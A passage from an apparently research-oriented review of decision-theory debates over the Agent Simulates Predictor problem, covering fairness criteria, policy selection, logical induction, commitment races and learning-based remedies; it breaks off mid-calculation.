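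Vladimir Nesov leaned towards Kosoy's view that logical ASP is unfair, but thought it held an important clue about commitment races, in which each party tries to fix its own move first so that the others have to adapt to it. Nesov asked what a predictor should do when the agent can manipulate it. If the predictor starts to scheme, it becomes one more agent with goals of its own and is no longer a predictor. Perhaps it can only give up, which in ASP works as a commitment. On this reading, the weak predictor and the always-defecting program are already committed because of the kind of program they are. A general agent is committed only to its preferences, so to commit first it would have to act without using what it knows.

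The stronger party can lose because the weaker party exploits its ability to adapt. But this doesn't settle when a general agent should refuse to adapt. Refusing would be pointless against the one-line program, which can't respond to anything.

### Logic inserted by hand

Kosoy also objected to making "settings in which logic is inserted ad hoc" requirements. In the repeated problem, the agent can judge a predictor by the payoffs, however the predictor works inside. In the logical version, someone has to choose the predictor's axioms, the limit on its search and what it does when it finds no proof. Even the order of the search can matter, as it does when the predictor's axioms are contradictory. Whether a theory passes the test might therefore depend on these choices.

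A logical inductor avoids some of this arbitrariness because it is defined by a general property rather than a particular choice of axioms and limits. Demski had specified the predictor as a logical inductor when first asking Kosoy about ASP. Kosoy accepted logical inductors as one way to define a weak predictor, but still saw no reason to make the resulting problem a requirement.

Demski acknowledged a related weakness in policy selection, a logical solution to ASP in which the agent chooses a policy early. The designer has to pick a slow-growing function f(n) that determines how long the agent thinks before it chooses its policy for day n. A slower-growing f appears to give the agent more of the benefit of deciding before it knows too much, but the agent also takes longer to perform well. Demski would accept an adjustable number if a larger one were always better, but here the designer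 can overshoot, and no principle determines the right value. Demski also saw much the same problem in Kosoy's learning-based remedy for counterfactual mugging, where someone has to decide how long commitments last. Kosoy thought that the agent might be able to choose any finite limit for itself as it went along.

### Can a weak predictor be right about a strong agent?

Kosoy also objected that ASP makes two conflicting assumptions, that the agent is far more powerful than the predictor and that the predictor is right even in the first round. A much stronger agent can run the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts, which logicians call diagonalization.

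Demski replied that the agent can do this but can also choose not to. It has no special motive to make the prediction false, so the predictor has no reason to expect it to.

The payoffs support only half of this reply, because an agent that cares only about money has a motive to falsify the prediction if it finds the box full, but not if it finds the box empty. When the box is full, two-boxing would falsify the prediction and pay $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. When it is empty, one-boxing would falsify the prediction but pay nothing instead of $1,000.

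A weak predictor can still correctly predict that this agent will two-box. In LaVictoire's second case, for example, the predictor can use a short general argument to work out what an agent with an unlimited search will do. Kosoy's two assumptions are therefore compatible, so this objection doesn't show that ASP is incoherent. It shows only that a weak predictor can't reliably make a correct prediction of one-boxing unless the agent would leave the extra $1,000 behind or settle its choice before it knew what was in the box. Demski preferred the second option, in which the agent decides early enough for the slower predictor to see its choice.

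Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor gets the first round right. If the agent had already met many predictors, it would have learned that one-boxing gets the box filled, and the problem would be the learning version again. Demski answered that each party receives the other's source code. This answers the question only if the agent has reason to trust the code and can work out from it how an early decision would affect the prediction.

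### What counts as a fair problem?

Much of the disagreement is about what "fair" means. Leong had raised this earlier in 2019, in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, and received answers from Wei Dai, Slepnev and Taylor, among others. Leong started from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which treats Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not how it decides. Yudkowsky gives the same condition in general form in *Fair problem class* (2017). The single-encounter version of ASP meets some of the proposed conditions and fails others.

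| Condition for a fair problem | Does single-encounter ASP meet it? |
|---|---|
| Payoffs depend only on the agent's choices and policies (Yudkowsky) | No |
| Payoffs depend only on the agent's actions and its use of time, memory and similar resources (Benson-Tilsen) | Only for some predictors |
| The problem belongs to one of three formal classes (Slepnev) | No |
| Over a long series of instances, only the agent's policy matters (Taylor) | Not alone, but a suitable series does |
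| The problem captures some aspect of a real one (Wei Dai) | Yes, if it is a good model of bargaining |
| Any sophisticated agent should be able to solve it (Kosoy) | Kosoy doubts it |

ASP fails Yudkowsky's condition because two programs that make the same choice can receive different payoffs. Suppose both one-box, but one does so immediately and the other first performs a calculation too long and irregular for the predictor to follow. The predictor fills the box only for the first program, which gets $1,000,000, while the second gets nothing.

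Yudkowsky's example of an unfair problem is more extreme than ASP. It pays $10 for choosing X over Y, but only to an agent that chose X because X comes first alphabetically. An agent that chose X for the money gets nothing. In ASP, an agent that wants money can still win if it decides in a way the predictor can follow.

Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) tries to accommodate such cases. Suppose a program can output A or B, and its payoff depends only on this output and on whether it ran for a short or a long time, so there are four possible payoffs. If the program can quickly work out which is highest, it can stop at once to get a "short" payoff or keep running to get a "long" one. Leong calls this problem fair in a limited sense, because a program can get the best result whatever the payoffs are. Fairness then becomes a matter of degree, measured by how much extra thinking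 a program can do before its run no longer counts as short.

For a predictor that searches for proofs, however, the length of the proof matters more than the agent's running time. A program that counts to a trillion and then returns "one box" runs for a long time, but there is a short proof of what it returns. Another program might run just as long on a calculation with no shortcut and return the same answer, but only the first program gets the million. ASP meets Benson-Tilsen's condition more easily if the predictor simulates the agent for a fixed time and leaves the box empty when the time runs out.

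Slepnev had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problem for updateless decision theory: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in a logic of provability. None covers ordinary programs with limited computing power. Slepnev said ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit, but left open whether someone could find a better class.

Taylor's answer places each instance of ASP in a long sequence, where the agent and the predictor in later instances have enough computing power to simulate all the earlier ones. If the predictor is a logical inductor, it eventually learns any policy that the agent follows consistently, whatever the agent's source code. In the long run, it therefore treats two agents with the same policy the same way. This is a good argument that the sequence is fair, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular instance is. The sequence also already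 has much of the structure of the learning version.

Wei Dai cared less about formal conditions and connected ASP to bargaining, quoting an example from another text. A human and a powerful agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since $1 is better than nothing, so the human gets $9. The quoted text adds that it seems unsatisfactory for greater predictive power to harm an agent. Leong replied that this is simply a consequence of living among other agents, who may even have reason to get rid of a player for being too rational.

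Leong also suspected that an agent which does well on problems like ASP must do badly on others. Wei Dai disagreed, answering that one could build an agent that first works out what kind of problem it faces and then applies whichever theory is best for it. That works when the extra computation doesn't affect the outcome, but in ASP the predictor has to follow this step as part of the agent's program, and it may make the agent too complicated to predict. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* makes a similar point, that code for handling more situations lengthens the running time and may make the best option unavailable. Wei Dai's construction may still work if the agent can recognise ASP with little computation, but that is an extra assumption.

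Wei Dai's practical point still holds despite this difficulty. If advanced agents are going to meet weaker ones that reason about them, calling ASP unfair won't prevent their losses. Leong had said from the start that unfair problems can still be worth studying. Kosoy used "fair" for problems that any sophisticated agent should be able to solve, and pseudocausality later made that idea more exact for the learning setting. One can therefore reject ASP as a requirement and still want to know how an agent should handle it.

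### Work on logical versions since 2019

ASP has attracted little new work under that name. LessWrong's page for the topic lists eight posts, all from before the August 2019 exchange, but the page is a stub and may not include later ones. The research programme that Kosoy preferred has continued, and *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to calls for mentorship applicants from 2025 and 2026.

Demski also kept working on the questions that make ASP difficult. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* looks for an account of what would happen if an agent acted differently, including when the answer depends on logic. It argues that what an agent expects if it *were* to take an action should equal what it expects given that it *does* take it. Otherwise, Demski claims, someone can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. This rule alone wouldn't make an agent one-box in ASP once the agent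 was certain of the prediction, as Drescher's original example showed.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* why learning researchers can't simply leave logic out. The dominant theories of rational choice assume that an agent can carry out every relevant computation, which leads to contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent. They point out that games between rational agents are decision problems of this kind, so the difficulty also arises outside puzzles about predictors.

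Researchers have also kept studying proof-based agents, partly because the agents' reasoning is hard to understand. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* returns to a game between two programs that each cooperate if and only if there is a proof that the other cooperates. ("Fair" here describes the player, not the problem.) The programs cooperate, but the post's author found the original proof discouraging, because even after working through it they couldn't imagine being one of the players and deciding to cooperate. An equivalent definition of the players gave an elementary proof that spells out the reasoning. The post adds that playing fair isn't playing to win, since earlier work had already defined a "prudent" player that does better.

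## Can a learner one-box when no later round rewards it?

A learner that faces a predictor which goes by past choices one-boxes for the sake of later rounds. How much those rounds must matter depends on how long the predictor takes to respond. Suppose that it fills the opaque box only after the agent has one-boxed k times in a row, and that the agent starts with no record. An agent that one-boxes forever earns nothing for k rounds and $1,000,000 in every round after that. An agent that two-boxes forever earns $1,000 a round. The total values are

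one-boxing forever: γᵏ × 1,000,000 / (1 − γ)

two-boxing forever: 1,000 / (1 − γ)

so one-boxing is better when γᵏ is above 0.001.

| Discount factor γ | Largest k at which one-boxing is better |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 65 |
| 0.99 | 687 |
| 0.999 | 6,904 |

At γ = 0.9 and k = 65, one-boxing forever is worth about $10,600 and two-boxing forever is worth $10,000. If the predictor requires one more round (k = 66), one-boxing forever is worth only about $9,550.

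Long gaps between encounters have the same effect as a low γ. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per day has a discount factor of only about 0.026 per encounter if it meets the predictor once a year. If the predictor requires two one-boxings in a row, this agent does better by always two-boxing.

### Is the steep discounter making a mistake?

In the thread under Finnveden's post, Demski raised the case of long gaps between rounds, and Kosoy replied that an agent in that situation should two-box. The agent prefers a small gain now to a large one later, and two-boxing gives it the small gain now. Given how the agent weighs present and later gains, any strategy that one-boxes in some rounds is worth less to it than always two-boxing.

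Demski answered that this makes the discounting "wrong" in the way hyperbolic discounting is wrong. A hyperbolic discounter might divide a reward d days away by d + 1. It prefers $100 today to $150 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $150 counts as only $75. But it prefers $150 in eleven days to $100 in ten, because these count as $12.50 and about $9.09. Ten days later it will change its mind without having learned anything new, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. Demski's two-boxer has a similar problem. It wants both boxes today, and it would gladly bind itself to one-box next time if the predictor could see it do so, but when the next round comes it wants both boxes again.

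The comparison holds only in part. With a constant γ, the passage of time alone never reverses a preference. The two-boxer changes its mind because the predictor has acted in the meantime, so one-boxing can no longer affect what is in the box. Kosoy pointed out that an agent with a visible way to bind itself would take both boxes today and bind itself for tomorrow, which gives it "the best of both worlds". Its wish to bind itself therefore doesn't show that two-boxing today was a mistake. Demski found it plausible, though not obvious, that the whole question depends on the right way to discount. The alternative was a notion of regret that compares the two-boxer with the one-boxing strategy it can imagine. A learner with low regret of this kind would one-box.

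Kosoy avoids steep discounters by studying what happens as γ approaches 1. For any fixed k, γᵏ also approaches 1, so one-boxing is better once γ is close enough to 1. One could instead fix γ and study what the agent does after a very long time, but rewards that late may be worth almost nothing to the agent. At γ = 0.9, all the rounds after the hundredth together carry less than 0.003% of the total weight. Kosoy is also interested in "anytime" algorithms, which run without knowing γ but have a performance guarantee that depends on it. These are impossible in some settings. A "semi-anytime" algorithm needs only a lower bound on γ, and its guarantee improves as the bound rises.

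Taking this limit makes sense for agents that have to learn everything, but it does not answer Demski's strongest case. In that case, the agent and the predictor both think for a while before the first round, and the predictor is likely to get even that round right. An agent that cares only about the first round then gets $1,000,000 if it predictably one-boxes and $1,000 if it predictably two-boxes, so impatience can't explain why it would two-box.

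Demski's predictor here is a logical inductor with access to the agent's source code, so it can learn from similar computations instead of from past rounds. Demski accepted that an agent that steeply discounts future rewards is right to two-box if the predictor's first guess is fixed or random. The remaining disagreement was about predictors that can look ahead.

### The last encounter

A patient agent faces the same difficulty if it knows that an encounter is its last. Its record can no longer affect later rounds, so it two-boxes, and Demski noted that even a weak predictor can foresee this.

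If the agent and the predictor both know which round is last, the incentive to one-box can disappear from every round, starting with the last. Suppose there are ten rounds. The predictor foresees that the agent will two-box in round 10 and leaves the opaque box empty. Nothing the agent does in round 9 can change this, so it has no reason to one-box in round 9 either. The predictor foresees that too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The agent earns $10,000 in total, while an agent that predictably one-boxed would have earned $10,000,000.

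The unravelling depends on the predictor's foresight. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, and fills the box in round 1. One-boxing in round 9 then ensures that the box is full in round 10, even though the agent will take both boxes in that round. The agent one-boxes nine times, two-boxes once and earns $10,001,000, nearly all of which it would lose against the more perceptive predictor.

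The unravelling also happens only if the agent knows which round is last. If every round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the agent is in the same position as one with γ = 0.9 in an endless series. This uncertainty helps in many repeated games, but not if the agent has good reason to think it will never face such a predictor again.

### Deciding early

Demski's proposal for these cases starts from the fact that deliberation takes time. Suppose the agent can reason for a million steps before it has to act, and the predictor can follow only the first thousand. If the agent spends all its time calculating probabilities and chooses at the end, it will know by then what is in the box, and it will two-box. But it could settle on one-boxing at step 500, where the predictor can see it, and use the remaining steps to refine its probabilities. This works only if the predictor responds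 to the reasoning it sees, so it would not help in the first round against a predictor that learns only from past choices.

The agent must also be unable to reconsider its decision. If its program could reconsider at step 900,000, it would find a full box and take both, so a predictor that understood the program would ignore the decision at step 500. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* introduces the general puzzle that commitment can seem redundant if the chosen option is best anyway, and irrational if it is not. Here, the early decision isn't redundant, because the agent would otherwise two-box. Whether it looks irrational depends on when one assesses it. At step 500, it makes the difference between $1,000,000 and $1,000, but at the last step, keeping to it costs the agent $1,000.

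To show how an agent could learn that deciding early earns more, Demski imagines giving it the source code of a program that computes its final payoff, including the code of the predictor and of the agent itself. The agent spends the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems of the same sort, sampled at random. In each one, it tries only to get the highest score in that problem. It might find that when a small predictor can follow 10 steps, deciding at step 8 earns the million and deciding at step 50 earns $1,000. If it finds the same pattern with predictors that can follow 20 or 40 steps, it can learn to decide early whenever being predictable earns more.

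The agent learns from the practice problems, as it would from earlier rounds in the learning version. But it has no reputation to protect, because it never gives up score in one problem to gain in another. It can therefore one-box in what it knows to be its only real encounter.

The practice also uses up some of the predictor's thousand steps, because it is part of the program the predictor has to follow. Five practice problems of 80 steps each would leave the agent 600 steps in which to decide, but five of 800 steps each would run far past the point where the predictor stops following. Demski acknowledged that the agent might work out the value of an early decision too late, and that it could then probably do no better than two-box. The proposal is also informal, and nobody in the thread proved that an agent would learn the right lesson from small problems, or learn it quickly enough.

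### Learning to avoid expensive programs

Kosoy found the idea of an early decision "sort of reasonable" and sketched how to get a similar result with Turing reinforcement learning (TRL), Kosoy's name for a reinforcement learner connected to a computer. The agent can ask the computer to run any program for a limited time, and it assumes from the start that the answers will be consistent. Its hypotheses can describe part of the environment in terms of a program, such as "the box is full whenever program X returns 1". An ordinary learner must be able to calculate with every hypothesis on its list, whereas a TRL agent decides which programs are worth running and when, so running a program is one of its actions.

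Kosoy applied this to a repeated version of ASP. Each round has three steps:

1. The predictor sees the agent's internal state at the start of the round. It also knows the rest of the agent's source code and any random bits.
2. The predictor simulates the agent. It succeeds if the agent runs no program that is too expensive for the predictor.
3. If the simulation succeeds, the predictor fills the box when the agent is about to one-box and leaves it empty otherwise. If the simulation fails, the prediction may be wrong. Kosoy suggests assuming that the predictor then leaves the box empty.

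In dollars, the agent's payoffs are:

| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs no expensive program | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Runs an expensive program | $0 | $1,000 |

From these results, the agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis that the box will be full if it runs no expensive programs and one-boxes. This hypothesis guarantees $1,000,000 a round, the most the agent can get if it can't fool the predictor. As in XOR blackmail, an agent with low regret can't keep earning less than a true hypothesis guarantees, so it learns to one-box and not to run expensive programs.

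The agent in ASP lost because it could simulate the predictor, so Kosoy also considered a learning agent with a similar ability. This agent observes its own internal state and can learn exactly how the predictor's output depends on it. But a hypothesis about that dependence doesn't specify which states the agent will be in. In the worst case, the agent is always in a state for which the box is empty, so the hypothesis guarantees only $1,000 a round and, although true, doesn't affect what the agent does.

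In this construction, the reward for one-boxing comes in the same round, because the predictor simulates the current choice. The agent needs repetition only to learn. Once it has learned the hypothesis, it has the same reason to one-box in the last round as in any other, so backward induction from the last round does not undermine one-boxing in earlier ones. The construction does not help an agent that starts out ignorant and meets a predictor only once.

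The construction requires the agent to take seriously the possibility that merely running a program has side effects, such as causing a box to be empty. Kosoy thinks that realistic agents need to allow for this anyway, but it has a drawback, and Kosoy would prefer an agent that starts out expecting few side effects. Kosoy also assumes that no program keeps running from one round into the next, but doubts that this assumption matters in principle.

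The predictor's response to a failed simulation matters more. If it filled the box in that case, the agent would learn to run a program that takes too much compute to simulate, take both boxes and collect $1,001,000 every round. Kosoy had objected to such hand-added details in the logical version, though a learner can at least discover them from its payoffs.

### How long should a commitment last?

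An agent that decides early may make a bad commitment. Kosoy's safeguard, first proposed for counterfactual mugging, is to make commitments expire. With discount factor γ, the first L rounds carry 1 − γᴸ of the total weight, so a foolish commitment that lasts for the first ten rounds affects 65% of the total at γ = 0.9 but only 1% at γ = 0.999. A patient agent can therefore recover from such a mistake, while a steep discounter mostly can't. But if commitments expire too soon, the agent can miss out on rewards. For example, a ten-round commitment earns nothing from a predictor that rewards only commitments of at least 20 rounds.

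Demski listed three ways to limit how long the commitment lasts. The agent could set a time limit when it commits. It could instead name a later time at which it will set the limit, so that it can learn more first. Or it could name an ordinal and then a smaller ordinal at every step, until it reaches zero and the commitment ends.

Ordinals continue the sequence 0, 1, 2, … beyond all the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. An agent that starts at ω must name a finite number at the next step, because every ordinal below ω is finite. If it names 50, it can stay committed for at most 50 more steps. An agent that starts at ω + 3 can count down to ω first, which gives it three more steps to learn before it must pick a finite number. An agent that starts at ω × 2 can also choose how long to wait, by naming ω + 7 or ω + 7,000 as its next ordinal. Every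 descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so the commitment must expire, though no one can say at the start when.

This scheme replaces the choice of a number with the choice of a starting ordinal, and there is no largest ordinal. Demski wanted to define regret first, then judge a commitment scheme by whether it helps the agent achieve a good regret bound. Defining regret relative to the commitments a scheme allows would instead give each scheme its own standard of success.

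### Policy selection and the choice of f(n)

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes a different approach, in which the agent makes one early choice and never revisits it. For problem n, the agent has time to run a logical inductor up to stage n. It pauses at a much earlier stage, f(n), which might be log n, and uses the inductor's beliefs at that point to choose a policy. A policy is a program that takes the later beliefs, from stage n, and returns an action. The agent picks the policy p with the highest value of

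E₍f(n)₎[ U | the agent adopts p ]

where E₍f(n)₎ is the expectation according to the early beliefs. Now and then it adopts a random policy instead, so that its estimates for other policies stay accurate. The agent can still use everything it learns later, but only in the way that its policy lays down.

In ASP, the predictor runs to stage g(n) < n, and the agent chooses its policy at stage f(n). Let n be a million and g(n) a thousand. If f(n) is log₂ n, the agent chooses at about stage 20, before it can work out what the predictor will do. At that stage, one-boxing still predicts a full box, so the agent chooses to one-box. The predictor has time to compute this choice, and it fills the box. If f(n) were n/2, the agent would choose at stage 500,000, long after it could have worked out the prediction, and it would two-box.

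The best policy also depends on how the predictor's belief determines the amount in the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can one-box with a probability just above 95% and average about $1,000,050. If the amount is proportional to the predicted probability, the agent should always one-box.

A slow-growing f also helps in a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin flip with a mathematical fact, such as whether a certain digit of π is even. The agent agrees to pay only if it chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit, so a digit that is easier to calculate requires a slower-growing f.

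But a logical inductor's beliefs at an early stage may be nonsense. As Demski notes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), they may not even reflect how poor they are, so the agent can't count on noticing that it should wait. If f grows more slowly, the agent also has to wait longer for better beliefs. With f(n) = log₂ n, it chooses at stage 20 once n reaches about a million, but with f(n) = log₂ log₂ n, n must have more than 300,000 digits.

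No f suits every predictor, because for any f there could be a predictor that doesn't reach stage f(n). The slowest predictors resemble the program that always defects, which no early decision can influence. A designer therefore has to guess which predictors the agent will meet, and decide how much nonsense to accept in order to handle the weaker ones.

Readers of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggested ways around the choice. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like ASP at the beginning and decide as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the agent's initial beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise such a problem or know what to do about it. Richard Ngo proposed an extra stage, where beliefs from stage f(f(n)) determine how to use those from stage f(n), which determine how to use those from stage n. Martín Soto replied that extra stages protect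 the agent from learning too much too soon, but also give more influence to an even less informed selector. Soto considers the general problem unsolvable, because an agent can't tell which facts it would be better off not using unless it has already thought about them or happened to start with the right beliefs. This seems right for an f that has to work on every problem, though some choices of f may still work well on the problems an agent is likely to meet.

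Demski also described Troll Bridge, a problem that policy selection fails for every f that keeps growing. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses while exploring at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing yields 0. It would never cross deliberately, so if it did cross, it would have to be exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The claim that crossing yields 0 would therefore be true if it were provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. A slow f only delays the agent's discovery of this proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

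### Commitment races

The predictor in ASP has nothing to gain from the agent's choice. The agent only needs to decide before the predictor stops following it, so any step up to the thousandth is early enough. If the predictor were another agent with its own interests, it would also have a reason to decide first.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can follow. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Agents that care only about consequences adapt to any commitment they learn about, so each gains by committing before it learns about the other's. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

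"First" here refers to what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not to clock time. In ASP, the agent may be a million times faster than the predictor, but by simulating the predictor it puts itself in the position of the driver in a game of chicken who sees the other driver throw out the steering wheel.

Agents can come into conflict even if they commit only to resist unfair demands. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the two are dividing 100 units, and one of them can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50.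 The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the one that can use everything and 33 to the other. If each has committed to the solution that favours it, their claims total about 117 units, and each regards the other as the bully.

Two updateless agents would both benefit from thinking longer before they commit, but each does better if it commits while the other is still thinking. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The agents have less time to choose, and they must choose whole policies, which is harder than choosing single actions. Each also decides without observing the other, so neither can learn from how the other behaves. An updateless agent does well against opponents that adapt to it, but two updateless agents may commit to incompatible policies.

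One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas a program can do so by changing its code, and that reputation may restrain such programs less than it restrains people. This reply gives a reason for concern but doesn't show how often agents would race. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is big.

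Expiring commitments limit the harm from a deadlock, which ends when one side's commitment runs out, but an agent whose commitment expires sooner is easier to outwait. In the 2019 thread, Demski thought such commitments generally lead to the right choice except in games where races arise. Demski had "a little hope" for a version with neither races nor an arbitrary cutoff, but agreed that the prospects didn't look good and that it was reasonable not to count such problems as "fair".

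## How do the parts of the two versions correspond?

In 2018, Abram Demski gave the name "logical time" to the kind of order that decides a commitment race. A chess player considering a bishop move may play out the game mentally, see that they would lose within a few moves, and leave the bishop where it is. The imagined game never happens on the board, but the real move depends on its result and so comes later in logical time. Demski offered the term as an aid to intuition and was not interested in attempts to define it formally.

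Logical time suggests how to pair the parts of the two versions:

| Learning version | Logical version |
|---|---|
| Earlier rounds | Similar computations that are small enough to work through |
| Experience | Thinking time |
| A predictor with more data | A predictor with a stronger logic |
| Prediction error | The risk that added axioms are inconsistent |
| The discount factor γ | The chance that a program gets to run for another step |
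| Random exploration | A rule that makes the agent take any action it proves it won't take |

The match is nearly exact for the discount factor and weakest for exploration.

### Smaller computations as earlier rounds

In Demski's proposal for deciding early, practice problems take the place of earlier rounds. They include the same game with less thinking time for both players, so Demski concludes that all games are repeated games in logical time. An agent could therefore play tit-for-tat in a single Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating if its opponent cooperated in those shorter versions.

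In the learning version, however, repetition both gives the agent information and rewards it for building a good record. Smaller computations clearly provide the information, but whether they also provide the reward depends on how the agents decide. Demski considers agents that rank their actions by a logical inductor's conditional expectations. These agents learn from similar computations and, roughly speaking, reach a correlated equilibrium with each other, in which no player gains by departing from what a shared signal recommends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Because these agents consider only the payoff of the present decision, they do worse in that decision. To cooperate, an agent would have to treat its answer in a small game as something its opponent will look at in a larger one.

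Thinking time can replace experience only in part. Demski agrees with Kosoy that an agent needs experience to learn the rules of chess, but holds that an agent that knows them should be able to improve by thinking rather than by playing more games on a board.

Kosoy's Turing reinforcement learner, which can run programs on an attached computer, keeps the two kinds of evidence separate. Suppose the opaque box is full whenever a short program X returns 1 for that round, but X takes an hour to run and the agent must choose within a minute. The agent can learn this rule from a few rounds because the rule is simple, but it can't use it in time. A much longer program Y gives the same answers as X in a second. A rule stated in terms of Y would be usable, but it is so complicated that learning it directly would take an enormous number of rounds. Between rounds, the agent can run both programs on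 many inputs and learn that they agree, which gives it a rule that is both well supported and fast enough to use.

Kosoy thinks one could turn this story into a rigorous requirement that the agent have enough "physical" samples for the claim about the box and enough "mathematical" samples for the claim about the programs. The agent needs both kinds. For example, it could not learn from computation alone that the box has anything to do with X.

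### Proof length and logical strength

Demski's most precise picture of logical time uses proofs. If a theorem prover lists theorems in order of proof length, facts with shorter proofs come earlier. An agent that searches longer proofs than its predictor is later in logical time. But a stronger logic can have a much shorter proof of the same fact, so a predictor with stronger axioms may prove early what the agent proves late or never. Events therefore have two orderings, one by proof length and one by the strength of the logic.

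In LaVictoire's failing case, the agent searches through longer proofs and the predictor uses a stronger logic, so each can predict the other. The agent can't recognise this loop using its weaker logic, so it treats the predictor's short search as already finished and beyond influence. Someone who trusts the stronger logic can see that agents do better if they act as though they control the prediction.

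In the learning version, data can give a slow predictor a similar advantage. A predictor with records of 10,000 similar agents may need only a millisecond to foresee a decision that takes the agent an hour to reach. Extra axioms and extra records both give the predictor information that it would otherwise need much more calculation to obtain.

Both sources of information can mislead. A learned prediction may be wrong because the new case differs from the old ones, and an added axiom may make the predictor's system inconsistent. Demski notes that the second risk is easy to forget because we usually assume we can add axioms safely.

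The comparison is limited because the two risks are distributed differently. A learner with a 1% error rate makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 predictions. A proof system with a 1% chance of being inconsistent will most likely make none, but if it is inconsistent, it can prove anything, and none of its predictions can be trusted. An agent can estimate the learner's error rate from its past predictions. A perfect record is weaker evidence that the proof system is consistent, since the shortest proof of a contradiction may be longer than any proof the predictor has needed so far.

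According to Demski, logical induction largely merges the two orderings, computing time and logical strength, because a logical inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would predict. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, for instance, that an inductor comes to expect that proofs up to a given length in a consistent stronger theory won't reach a contradiction. So an inductor that learns only from the theorems of PA can come to rely on short proofs in ZFC, although PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent.

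Mutual prediction is still possible with a single ordering, even though two agents can't each be later than the other, because inductors can predict each other from similar cases without running each other's programs. If an agent settles into a reliable pattern, an inductor with much less computing time can forecast its choices accurately. The forecast always has some chance of being wrong, so the agent's actual decision adds a little information that the predictor did not have.

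Demski regards the purely logical case as a "degenerate extreme" of the logical induction case. In logical induction, early predictions are often accurate but always fallible. In the purely logical case, predictions can be wrong only if the axioms are inconsistent, and people usually take their consistency for granted. This is an interpretation rather than a theorem, but it explains why it seems so strange for a weak predictor to be certainly right about a strong agent, when it seems ordinary for one to be usually right.

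### Logical induction as sequence prediction

Scott Garrabrant's universal inductors restate logical induction as the prediction of a string of bits, which is a standard problem in learning theory. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions P₁, P₂, P₃, … over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. It has to meet two conditions:

1. A program can calculate Pₙ(σ), the probability at stage n that the string begins with the finite string σ.
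2. If we treat "bit k is 1" as a logical sentence for each k, the probabilities form a logical inductor that receives no theorems beyond pure logic.

We get a logical inductor for PA by letting each bit stand for a basic sentence of arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Whenever PA proves something, we condition on the corresponding fact about the bits. Suppose bit 12 stands for "the agent one-boxes" and bit 30 for "the predictor fills the box", and the four combinations of these bits are equally probable at first. If PA proves that the two sentences are equivalent, the two combinations in which the bits differ fall to 0% and the other two rise to 50% each. If PA later proves that the predictor fills the box, the probability that the agent one-boxes rises to 100%.

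Conditioning the same universal inductor instead on the theorems of ZFC yields a logical inductor for ZFC. A weak logic and a strong one then differ in which bits the predictor has information about. This is the best support for treating a stronger logic as the counterpart of more data, since the extra axioms here literally serve as extra data.

Logical inductors also do well as ordinary sequence predictors. The usual ideal there is the universal semimeasure, which combines the predictions of every program that might be producing a sequence and gives more weight to simpler programs. It predicts as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error, but no program can compute it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting beliefs dominate the semimeasure, meaning that for some constant c above zero, they give every finite string at least c times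 the probability the semimeasure gives it. If c were 1/1,000, the inductor's total disadvantage would never exceed about 10 bits of surprise, however long the sequence.

Domination holds only in the limit, so the inductor may predict much worse at any finite stage. Garrabrant presented the construction informally, without proofs, and left open whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other. More importantly for Newcomb's problem, sequence prediction covers only beliefs, while an agent must also make choices, which affect what the predictor does.

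### Programs that may stop at any step

Kosoy described a closer match, which does include choices. Two players submit programs that can read each other's code. The programs run side by side, and each must have an answer ready at every step. After each step, the run stops with a fixed probability s. When it stops, the players receive one payoff, based on the programs' answers at that moment.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kosoy proposes a program that is a counterpart of tit-for-tat. It starts with "cooperate", simulates the other program, and copies that program's answers as they appear. Kosoy claims that if s is small enough, two such programs are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

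Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that copying takes one step. A program that always cooperates with the copier gets 3, no matter when the run stops.

A program that always defects gets 5 if the run stops at the first step, before the copier has reacted, and 1 if it stops later. Its expected payoff is

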